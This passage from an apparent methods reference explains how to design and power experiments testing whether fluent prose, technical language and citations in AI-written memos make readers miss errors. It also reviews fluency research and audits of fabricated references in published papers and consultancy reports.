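The choice of scale matters. In the middle row of the table, acceptance of right memos rises by 10 points and acceptance of wrong memos by 15, so a large enough study would report a statistically significant interaction in percentage points. But discrimination has barely changed. Acceptance of right memos rose by less because it was already closer to 100%. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can fit a *probit* model, which works on the same scale as d′:

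chance of acceptance = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × right + b₂ × polished + b₃ × right × polished)

Here "right" is 1 for right memos and 0 for wrong ones, "polished" is 1 for polished memos and 0 for plain ones, and Φ turns a z value back into a percentage. b₁ is the d′ for plain memos, and b₃ is the change in d′ when the memos are polished. In the table, b₃ is −0.02 if readers only become more willing to accept memos and −0.38 if they get worse at telling right memos from wrong ones.

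A study can't estimate b₃ if all its texts contain errors. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes a planned experiment that varies how fluent an AI system's explanations are but keeps the same analysis, which contains one logical error. A test of fluency should hold the content fixed, but the abstract describes no version without the error.

Before collecting data, the researcher should preregister the study, which means publishing its hypothesis, main measure, sample size and rules for excluding participants. She could look for an effect on acceptance, confidence, trust or reading time, either among all readers or only among experts. If she tests 20 such outcomes and polish affects none of them, she should still expect about one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

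### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a rise in false acceptance from 45% to 60%. The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning that if the rise is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The number of independent judgements needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.60, this is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 judgements of wrong memos per version.

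Detecting an interaction requires more judgements, because the researcher is comparing two differences, one for wrong memos and one for right memos, and chance affects all four rates. If acceptance is near 50% in every cell, the sum in the square brackets doubles, and she needs about 340 judgements per cell to detect a 15-point interaction. With four cells instead of two, the total rises from 340 judgements to 1,360. To detect the fall in discrimination shown in the last row of the table, a test of the change in d′ needs about 380 judgements per cell.

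Many studies of how people judge text are much smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined experiments in which people rate machine-written text. In 2019, the most common design at a leading conference had three people rate 100 items. In typical conditions, this design has too little power to reliably detect an effect smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

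These calculations assume that the judgements are independent, but a reader will judge several memos, and a lenient reader will tend to accept most of them. If each reader judges m memos of the same version, the researcher should multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between readers. If each reader judges ten memos and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so 170 judgements become 323, which takes 33 readers per version.

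A researcher can give each reader both plain and polished memos to reduce the uncertainty that comes from some readers being more lenient than others. A lenient reader will accept more of both, so the leniency cancels out of the comparison. Some uncertainty remains because polish affects some readers more than others. Readers who see both styles may also guess what the study is about.

### Why the texts are a sample too

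Adding readers can't make up for having too few texts. Suppose that polish raises false acceptance by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across memos. A researcher who tests eight memos, each in both versions, will have a standard error of at least 20/√8, or about 7 points, however many readers she recruits. Her power can't exceed about 45% with eight memos, or about 98% with 32.

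*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) describes this limit in general terms. Judd and his colleagues say it surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will always give adequate power. Studies in one field they mention had an average of 80 participants but only 12 "targets", the things participants respond to. Ignoring the variation between targets also makes false positives more common, because researchers can mistake a peculiarity of the chosen texts for an effect of the feature.

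Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe this happening in research on whether jurors believe child witnesses. Early studies each compared one child with one adult giving the same scripted testimony. Some found the child less credible, some found no difference, and others found the child more credible. When Wells and two colleagues instead used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between age groups. Wells and Windschitl say that studies with only one child and one adult witness have a functional sample size of one, regardless of the number of participants.

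Having two texts of each kind is not much better. If two plain memos and two polished ones are about different subjects, and polish has no effect, there is still a one in three chance that both memos of one kind will be more convincing than both of the other. With enough readers, this chance difference will be statistically significant. Finding an interaction doesn't rule out that the difference is due to chance, since a peculiarity of one text can affect some readers more than others.

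Content-matched versions remove most of this problem because the same memo appears in both conditions. But readers may still be responding to a peculiarity of one rewrite, such as an unusually good opening sentence in the polished reminder memo.

Researchers easily overlook the need to test more texts. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of a fictional study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions, and the researcher drew a conclusion about gender. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied objected that there was only one person of each gender. When the description gave the two people's names, 63% did. A reader checking a study of AI-written analysis can likewise name the specific text, replacing "polished memos" with "the polished memo about text-message reminders".

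If the experiment can't use longer sessions, the best remedy is to give different readers different texts. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants each judge 15 targets. Giving each participant their own set, instead of one shared set, raises the number of targets from 15 to 450 without adding any judgements. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found the same advantage in simulations based on people's ratings of summaries. Writing and checking 450 sets of matched memos may be impractical, so Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to split the participants into three groups of ten and give each group a different set of 15 targets, for a total of 45.

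The analysis should then treat both readers and texts as *random effects*, meaning samples from larger groups that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that she doesn't need to have drawn the texts at random, as long as she could have chosen others. The model should also let the effect of polish vary between readers and between texts. A model that only lets some memos be more convincing than others would miss the 20-point variation in the example above.

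### Common faults

Making prose more fluent often makes it clearer. For example, "A similar trend was observable in respect of non-participating sites" in the plain memo might become "Missed appointments fell just as much at clinics without reminders" in the polished one. The second sentence is smoother, but it also makes the error easier to catch. If fluency makes readers less critical and clarity helps them find errors, the two effects could cancel out, and the researcher would see no difference between the memos. The researcher can check for a difference in clarity by asking readers factual questions about the memo. If readers of the polished version answer more of them correctly, that version is also clearer.

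Length is hard to test on its own because long explanations usually contain more information. A reader who trusts a six-page memo more than a two-page one may be responding sensibly to the extra evidence. An experiment could separate the two effects with three memos: a short one, a longer one that only repeats the same points, and one of that longer length that adds new evidence. Comparing the short memo with the repetitive one tests length, although repetition may have an effect of its own. The effect of the added evidence is the difference between the two long memos.

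Evidence about *mediation*, or how a feature has its effect, is often weaker than evidence for the effect itself. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns readers a polished or unpolished version of a memo. Polish raises acceptance by 15 percentage points and ratings of ease by one point on a seven-point scale. Among readers of the same version, those who rated the memo one point easier were 8 percentage points more likely to accept it. In a standard mediation analysis, she would multiply the one-point increase in ease by 8 and attribute 8 of the 15 percentage points to ease.

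But she randomized only the memo's polish, not how easy readers found it. Readers who already believe in reminders may find the memo easier to read and also be more likely to accept it. Readers may also rate a memo as easy because they have accepted it. In either case, ease could account for none of the 15 points, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

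A stronger design also controls the proposed mediator. To test whether polish works by making the author seem expert, the researcher could tell half the readers nothing about the author and tell the other half that a trainee wrote every memo. If polish raises acceptance by 15 points in the first group but only 5 in the second, telling readers that a trainee wrote the memos removed 10 points of the effect. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* explains that designs of this kind need weaker assumptions than mediation analysis but can't fully identify the mechanism. The first group may have inferred expertise from the polish, or polish may matter less to people who already know who wrote a memo.

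Researchers also sometimes treat "no significant difference" as evidence that a feature has no effect. Suppose the false acceptance rates are 48% for plain memos and 53% for polished ones in a study with 170 judgements per version. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 16. The result is compatible with the 15-point effect that the study was designed to detect.

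To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher first has to say what counts as negligible, such as anything under 5 points in either direction. She then tests whether the data rule out larger effects. If polish has no effect, she would need about 1,700 independent judgements per version for an 80% chance of showing that its effect is negligible, ten times as many as she needed to detect a 15-point rise. The same applies to claims that a feature leaves discrimination unchanged and shifts only acceptance bias, because they also require showing that a difference is close to zero.

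### Tests for a claimed route

A well-designed experiment can show that polish makes readers miss errors in memos written for the experiment. Explaining how real AI-written analysis gets past readers also requires knowing whether that analysis has the same kind of polish and whether removing that polish would help. The following tests cover both questions. The list is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard.

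| Test | What remains possible if a study hasn't done it |
|---|---|
| The researchers varied the feature alone | Something else that changed with the feature caused the effect |
| Discrimination fell | Readers became readier to accept everything, right or wrong |
| Neutralising the feature restored detection | Other features of the text are enough to hide the error |
| The feature occurs in ordinary model output | The effect exists only in texts that researchers wrote to produce it |

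A feature that fails the discrimination test may still lead readers to accept more errors, as in the middle row of the earlier table. In that case, the claim should be that the feature makes readers more accepting, not that it hides errors.

Neutralising a feature means removing it from texts that already have it, for example by turning a model's polished memo into plain notes with the same content. Removing a feature may have no effect even when adding it to a rough text does. If the memo was also long and full of citations, readers may still trust it for those reasons after the polish is gone. The test should also measure discrimination, not only false acceptance.

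Researchers often create a feature in whatever way is convenient, so they can easily overlook whether it matches ordinary LLM output. For example, they might make a text more fluent by using short, common words. But the LLM rewrites in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* used longer and rarer words than the originals, and a model of reading times predicted that they would take longer to read per word. Researchers could therefore learn little about those rewrites from an effect of short words.

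Researchers also have to decide what counts as ordinary output. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared papers from before and after GPT models came into use, and human texts with LLM-modified versions. Stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") were more typical of the later papers but less typical of the LLM-modified texts. A feature that appears when a researcher asks a model to rewrite a paragraph may therefore be missing from documents that people produce with a model's help. It is safest to use the kind of document the study is about, such as memos that officials have received.

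## Fluent prose

The memo about text-message reminders reads smoothly, and on the usual account this helps hide its error in four steps. The text is easy to take in. The official feels that ease but may not notice that it comes from the wording. She then attributes it to the memo being true or to its author knowing the subject. Because the memo already seems right, she stops checking before she reaches the table on page five.

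Readers have some reason to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, point out that people mostly say what they believe, and that a fact has one true version but many false ones. A reader is therefore more likely to have seen the true version before, and familiar claims are easier to process.

Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, which depends on things like how clearly the words are printed, from the ease of working out what the words mean. Worries about polished AI text concern the second kind of ease, but most of the classic experiments varied the print or how often people had seen a claim.

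### Clear print, repeated claims and long words

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in colours that stood out well against a white background, and others in fainter colours. Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often than chance.

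The effect was small. Silva and colleagues report d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen score for clear print would be higher than a randomly chosen score for faint print about 54% of the time. Other experiments on legibility have produced values from 0.12 to more than 1.

The evidence for repetition is stronger. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies of this effect in *The truth about the truth* (2010). Silva and colleagues report that paper's estimate as d = 0.49, which corresponds to about 64% on the same measure. A polished memo benefits from this effect only if its claims are already familiar, so the larger figure is a poor guide to the effect of polish.

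Both effects are evidence of acceptance bias, not of poorer discrimination, because the colour of a statement about Osorno is unrelated to where Osorno is. The students also had little to judge by except their own knowledge and how the statement felt, whereas the official has a table that contradicts the memo.

People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In an experiment by Christian Unkelbach, participants judged obvious statements and were told whether they had answered correctly. The true statements always appeared in faint, hard-to-read colours and the false ones in strong colours. When participants then judged statements they couldn't be sure about, they called the faint ones true more often. Silva and colleagues repeated the procedure with 45 students and found that the link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition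 rather than colour.

They also calculated d′, which few studies of fluency do. After the training, d′ was 0.16 for statements that were hard to process and −0.29 for easy ones, a significant difference. The negative value means that the students accepted false statements more often than true ones. The researchers had chosen statements that people could hardly tell apart, and a few misleading ones could have produced this result. The difference therefore may not mean that ease makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

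*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repeated information seems truer to people judging whether it is true, and faker to people judging whether it is fake. An official who asks "Is this right?" and an auditor who asks "What's wrong with this?" may therefore respond differently to the same fluent memo.

Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 paper, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, comes closer to testing prose style. According to Neatorama's *The consequence of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity* (2009), he used a thesaurus to replace simple words in writing samples with flowery ones, and the 71 students who evaluated the samples thought the author was less intelligent the more complex the language was. The Daily Princetonian's *On erudite vernacular, i.e. big words* (2006) reports the same conclusion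 from the reverse substitution, in which shorter synonyms replaced complex words in graduate school applications. Neither account gives the size of the effect. Students seem to expect the opposite effect, since The Stanford Daily's *Eloquence or elitism?* quotes Oppenheimer's finding that most undergraduates admit to complicating their vocabulary to seem intelligent.

The students in Oppenheimer's study judged authors rather than claims, so the result supports the idea that readers think an author is more competent when the text is easier to read. It doesn't show whether readers would also miss more errors. The result also poses a problem for the usual account, because if needless complexity lowers readers' opinion of an author, the longer and rarer words in LLM rewrites should make readers trust those rewrites less.

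### Do readers think harder when reading is hard?

The last step, in which ease makes readers stop checking, is the one that would make them miss errors. Psychologists tested it in reverse, by looking at whether difficulty makes people think more carefully. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, the task is to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. (Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.) Students who read the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 of the three on average, compared with 2.45 for those who read them in a hard-to-read font. Alter and colleagues suggested that people mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

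The result appeared in at least three bestselling books. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) later combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. They solved an average of 1.43 problems with the clear font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% confidence interval for the difficult font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, so the pooled data could still allow a benefit, but one less than a tenth the size of the original. About 70% of the participants came from a single online experiment, but there was also no effect when every experiment had equal weight.

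Meyer and colleagues traced the original finding to one test question, the widget problem. In the difficult font, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of 20 in the clear font. Half of another 300 Princeton students had solved it, so the clear-font group had done unusually badly. If that group had matched the other Princeton students, the original difference wouldn't have been significant (p = 0.36).

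One defence was that the difficult font helps only people who can solve the problems once they think harder. Meyer and colleagues tested this and found no benefit among Yale undergraduates, people with high scores on an intelligence test, or the 2,145 people who solved all three problems after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. The difficult font slowed people down from about 50 seconds to 53, but they may have needed the extra time just to read the words.

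A different task is closer to the official's situation. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. *The Moses illusion* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) reported that people noticed the mistake more often when the print was hard to read. Two members of the Meyer team tried to replicate this and failed. They did replicate an effect of fonts on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they phrased the question differently.

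It is doubtful that difficult fonts even help memory, though Meyer and colleagues thought they might. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* found no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a hard-to-read font. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, found no effect on learning either, and noted that the hard-to-read materials in the original study were also unusual, which could have drawn extra attention to them.

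The experiments give some support to the idea that ease makes a claim seem true, and very little to the idea that it makes people think less carefully. They don't rule out the second effect for prose, because clumsy prose makes it harder to follow how one claim leads to the next, whereas a strange font makes each word harder to read. But the font result didn't replicate, so it isn't good evidence that polished writing stops readers from checking, and making a memo harder to read is a poor way to protect its readers anyway.

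### What the studies of AI text varied

In *Confidence without consensus*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) compared the original abstracts of 15 published urology studies with abstracts that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote about the same data. Eight urologists rated all 60 abstracts from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written which.

| Source of the abstract | Clarity and quality | Usefulness and credibility | Average number of numerical values |
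|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.52 | 3.39 | 29.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.48 | 3.42 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.21 | 3.28 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.50 | 3.35 | 34.5 |

Credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between sources. The only significant difference in quality was between GPT-5.5 and the human authors, who scored higher. If machine fluency gave a text a general advantage over expert writing, the models should have scored higher in at least one comparison.

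Still, the credibility result is weak evidence that writing style makes no difference. The urologists hardly agreed about which abstracts were credible. The reliability of their average ratings was 0.057, on a scale where 1 means the averages reflect consistent differences between abstracts and 0 means they reflect none. Ratings that noisy probably wouldn't reveal a modest effect. Published abstracts are also already polished, which leaves models little room to improve them.

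Hack and colleagues didn't vary fluency. The models read each paper without its abstract and chose which findings to report. GPT-5.5 included about twice as many numbers as the other sources, which Hack and colleagues suggest may have seemed mechanical and lowered its score. They acknowledge that having models rewrite the original abstracts without changing the content would have isolated style better. They also planted no errors, so the ratings can't show whether anyone would have missed one.

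"Provenance Density" is a panel that shows readers how many of a text's claims someone has verified. The experiment behind it kept fluency constant. Zhang and colleagues wrote fabrications, such as one about a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, and matched them to true summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. They also excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics. Someone who doesn't know China's dynasties has little chance of spotting an invented one, however well or badly the text is written.

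The summaries also differed in topic. Among participants who saw no label or panel, the fabricated summaries were about silk and matcha, and the true one was about quantum computing. These participants gave the true and fabricated summaries similar scores, but they may have found difficult physics harder to believe than stories about familiar goods. That could have hidden a real ability to recognise fabrications.

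The best evidence in that study that fluency made texts more believable comes from the participants' comments. One said the texts sounded "believable and well written", and another had judged accuracy by how the text "was worded and flowed". People can be wrong about why they believed something, but these comments at least fit the proposed explanation. The panel, which was always right in this experiment, had a large effect, raising the average for true summaries to 8.08 and lowering the average for fabrications to 3.93. Good prose evidently didn't stop people from doubting a text once they had a reason to.

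Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also use the term "fluency trap" in *Eroding the Truth-Default*. They analysed 918 judgements of news fragments by 154 people, on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 1 (definitely machine). Text from GPT-4 averaged 0.20, and text from the next most human-seeming model averaged 0.44. They attribute the gap to GPT-4's fluency, but they state that they didn't extract any features of the texts, so they assumed fluency without varying or measuring it. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored 0.47. Unless it writes much less fluently than GPT-4, something else must explain part of the difference. The scale also doesn't measure whether readers miss a text's errors, only whether they think a human or a machine wrote it.

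Of these projects, only the planned experiment that Essaied and colleagues presented at AMCIS 2026, an information systems conference, is designed to vary fluency. One group of experts would see an eloquent explanation and another a less fluent one, with the same logical error in both. The abstract lists "expected contributions" and reports no results, so it is not yet evidence that eloquence makes experts less vigilant.

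They suggest that AI prose misleads experts when its style matches what those experts expect, because this creates an illusion of good reasoning. If so, a memo in a health department's house style should mislead the department's officials more than it misleads equally knowledgeable people from elsewhere. The usual account, that prose misleads because it is easy to read, wouldn't predict that difference.

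### Grammar, readability and organisation

"Fluent" can mean at least three things. A text may be grammatically correct. It may be readable, with familiar words and sentences that a reader can follow the first time. Or it may be well organised, so that each point follows from the last and the reader can keep track of the argument. The versions of the reminder memo below differ in one of these properties at a time.

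| Property | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% because of the reminders." | "Missed appointment have fell from 20% to 14% because of the reminder." |
| Readability | The same sentence | "The reminders occasioned a diminution in non-attendance from 20% to 14%." |
| Organisation | The background, the results and the recommendation, each under its own heading | The same sentences without headings, and with the background scattered among the results |

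These properties could affect readers for different reasons. Grammatical mistakes slow readers a little, but they mainly suggest that the author was careless, and readers may wonder what else is wrong. Readability is closest to processing fluency, but it can also make errors easier to notice. Good organisation helps readers find the evidence, but orderly headings may also make a conclusion seem to follow when it doesn't.

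Loth and colleagues use different categories. Their "surface fluency" covers grammatical errors, vocabulary and variation in sentence length, while "discourse coherence" covers linking words and continuity of topic. They add "causal consistency", which includes whether claims follow logically and have a factual basis. Anyone studying missed errors has to separate causal consistency from fluency, because it is part of whether the analysis is correct.

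Research on readers of AI text has hardly begun to separate these properties. The German physicians' willingness to act on an abstract correlated with their ratings of its structure but not of its grammar, which doesn't establish that structure was the cause. Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators often confused criteria as different as correctness, relevance and consistency. A reader who rates a text as "well structured" may therefore mean only that she found it convincing, so researchers can't rely on such ratings to identify which property persuaded her.

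### An experiment that would tell them apart

The researcher could vary grammar, readability and organisation at once. Making each one stronger or weaker gives eight combinations, and each memo would appear in all eight, both with and without the error. With 32 memos, that comes to 512 texts. Each reader would judge eight different memos, one in each combination, four with the error and four without.

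This takes fewer readers than three separate experiments, because every judgement helps test all three properties. In the earlier example of plain and polished memos, detecting a fall in d′ from 0.80 to 0.42 took about 1,520 judgements. Testing three properties calls for a stricter significance level for each, which raises the total by about a third, to roughly 2,000 judgements, or 250 readers. The researcher would need about four times as many readers to detect an equally large interaction between two properties, such as bad grammar mattering only when the text is also hard to read.

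If 512 texts are too many to write and check, she could use four of the eight combinations, chosen so that each property is strong in half of them. But she could then no longer distinguish the effect of one property from the joint effect of the other two.

The table that exposes the error should stay in the same place in every version, even the better-organised ones. The researcher could put the table behind a link in an on-screen memo and record who opens it, which would directly test whether readers stop checking because the memo is easy to read. The invented figures below show how the results for readability might differ.

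| | Opened the table | Right memos accepted | Wrong memos accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 60% | 76% | 46% | 0.81 |
| Easy to read, and readers check less | 30% | 73% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Easy to read, and every claim seems truer | 60% | 86% | 61% | 0.80 |
| Easy to read, and the error is plainer | 60% | 76% | 32% | 1.17 |

The usual account predicts the second row. The third row is closest to what Reber and Schwarz found with coloured print. Real data might show a mix of effects. If a memo discourages checking but also makes its error easier to see, acceptance could stay the same, so the researcher needs the record of who opened the table as well as the verdicts.

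To test whether good grammar persuades readers by making the author seem competent, the researcher could tell half of them the earlier story about the copy editor who drew lots. If clean grammar raises acceptance only among readers who weren't told the story, those readers were probably treating the grammar as a sign of a careful author.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the test on memos that models wrote for real offices, weakening one property at a time. Current models make few grammatical mistakes, so grammar can help explain why readers trust a model's memo more than a colleague's rough draft, but it can hardly explain why they accept one model-written memo and reject another. Readability may vary more, because some models fill their memos with long, rare words. The researcher would have to make such a memo easier to read instead of harder, and the usual account predicts that readers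 would then miss more of its errors.

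## Signs of expertise: technical language, citations and named authorship

A reader may also trust a memo because it looks like an expert's work. The reminder memo might mention "prospective memory", list 40 references and carry the name of a senior epidemiologist. None of this is evidence about whether the reminders reduced missed appointments.

Fluent prose supposedly persuades readers by feeling easy to read, while signs of expertise persuade them by shaping what they believe about the author. Signs of expertise are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can change that belief without changing the text.

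### Technical language

Using a specialist term correctly usually takes training, so readers treat such terms as evidence of training. Technical detail can also take the place of a reason in an explanation, so that readers see something after the word "because" and don't notice that it explains nothing.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some explanations also included a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the reasoning. People with no training in neuroscience found the bad explanations much more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but the remark barely changed how satisfying they found the good ones. It also impressed students on a neuroscience course, but not experts.

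A test of discrimination needs this two-by-two design. Among untrained readers, the irrelevant remark narrowed the gap between good and bad explanations. But in a later replication, *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reported that the remarks raised ratings of good and bad explanations alike, which looks more like acceptance bias. Irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing in both experiments, but the results differ on whether it makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad.

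In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins asked people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. This doesn't settle why, because mentioning the brain might add the same appeal to any explanation. The bad one would then win whenever it alone mentioned the brain.

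The same paper reported that a plain reference to the brain worked as well as one with jargon. Longer explanations were also more satisfying, but this was a separate effect. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found the same appeal in other sciences when explanations referred to smaller components or more fundamental processes. The suggestion of a deeper mechanism may therefore impress readers more than the vocabulary does. That would also explain why Oppenheimer's students thought less of authors who used long words, since his substitutions made the text harder to read without making it seem deeper.

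The neuroscience experiments used explanations that researchers had written and measured how satisfying people found them, not whether anyone would act on them. A test with AI-written analysis could add one sentence to the reminder memo, just after the claim that the reminders caused the fall.

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Longer | "The clinics sent the messages on weekday mornings, in English and in Spanish." |
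| Deeper process, ordinary words | "Remembering to do something later depends on the front part of the brain." |
| Deeper process, technical words | "Prospective memory, as neuroimaging studies have shown, recruits the rostral region of prefrontal cortex." |

Comparing the first two versions tests the effect of length, comparing the second and third tests the appeal of a deeper process, and comparing the last two tests the effect of vocabulary. Each sentence would also go into the sound version of the memo.

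The researcher would also need to count how many technical details in officials' real memos play no part in the argument. Dense technical detail doesn't always help a text. In the study by Hack and colleagues, GPT-5.5's number-heavy abstracts got the lowest quality scores, though the readers were experts and the numbers were relevant.

### Why a reference persuades people who don't open it

A reference implies that a source exists and that it supports the claim. Checking both for 40 references, at ten minutes each, would take the official nearly seven hours. But she can see at a glance that the references have volume and page numbers and that some come from journals she respects.

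Citations used to be a reasonable cue. A writer who cited 40 papers had usually at least found them. The risk that a reader would look up a source deterred writers from inventing one, even if hardly any readers checked. Readers could generally assume that a cited source existed, though the details were never very reliable. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that about one in four references in medical journals contains some error.

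A language model can produce a correctly formatted reference without finding a source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models still invent references when they can search the web. The risk of being caught is a less effective deterrent here, because a writer who pastes in a model's reference list may not know that it contains invented references.

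Invented references may look especially familiar to experts. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the names credited on non-existent papers to real researchers where they could. Those researchers had published 69% more than those credited on comparable real references, and had 58% more citations. An official who skims the list and recognises several names may assume that the author knows the field.

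### How many references don't exist

The largest audit of medical papers is *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*. It reports on a program that scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, containing 125.6 million references. Of these, 97.1 million had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and the program compared each one with the record for its identifier.

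When the two didn't match, a language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) screened out differences of formatting, such as an abbreviated title. The program then searched four databases for the remaining titles. A reference counted as *fabricated* if its title appeared in none of them, and only as an error if the paper existed but the identifier was wrong.

By this definition, 4,046 references in 2,810 papers were fabricated. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold in three years.

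| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Three reviewers checked 500 references without knowing the program's verdicts on them, and found its precision to be 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged weren't fabricated. The check couldn't show how many fabricated references the program missed.

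The audit reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) probably missed most invented references. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could only catch an invented reference if it carried the identifier of a different paper. A reader made this objection in the comments under the article, adding that the wrong identifiers probably come from the automatic systems that publishers use to attach them.

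Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by not requiring an identifier. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers and counted those they couldn't find. Some real sources can't be found either, so they used the rate from before LLMs came into use as a baseline and attributed only the excess to LLMs. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of papers from the medical archive that the *Lancet* letter covered. That is about 20 times the rate in the letter for the end of 2025. The excess was 1.91% in SSRN, which collects working papers in social science and law and is closer to policy analysis.

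The method can't identify which individual references a model invented, and something else may have changed after 2022. Topaz and colleagues mention a rise in paper mills, companies that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible cause of the trend. But fields with more signs of LLM-assisted writing also had more untraceable references (a correlation of 0.44).

In both audits, the typical affected paper had a few bad references among many good ones. In the *Lancet* letter's data, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had one or two. If one reference in a list of 40 were invented, a reader who opened five at random would have a one in eight chance of finding it.

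CIDRAP reports that 18 of 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique didn't exist, though all 18 named real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow topic.

### NeurIPS, KPMG and Deloitte

Two of the best-known cases come from GPTZero, which sells a tool for checking references and so gains customers when people worry about false ones. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues ran the tool on 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They list 100 false references, in 51 papers according to the article's opening and 53 according to its table heading. At least three reviewers had read each paper. The company says one of its staff checked every flagged reference, and outsiders can check the published list.

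*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the conference's reply. The board said that in 2025 it had told reviewers to look out for invented references, and that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. An author may, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Several entries on GPTZero's list fit this explanation because they have a real title and invented authors.

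The consulting firm KPMG published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI to serve customers. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, GPTZero found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but got details wrong or made them up, and 12 were too vague to judge. The *Financial Times* verified the findings.

According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the KPMG report also made false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London use AI, and all four disputed them. GPTZero published its investigation about eight months after the report came out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how much of the report a model wrote.

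Governments have paid for similar work. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to partly refund a government department for a $290,000 report after a researcher in health and welfare law said the report was full of invented references (Fortune, 2025). The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Another Deloitte report, for a provincial health department in Canada, based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on papers that didn't exist, according to a later Fortune article (2025). Deloitte said that correcting the citations did not affect its recommendations.

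### Did the references persuade anyone?

These audits and cases show that false references got past reviewers, editors and clients. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references, and 85% of those references were still there. But none of this shows that the references made anyone accept the work.

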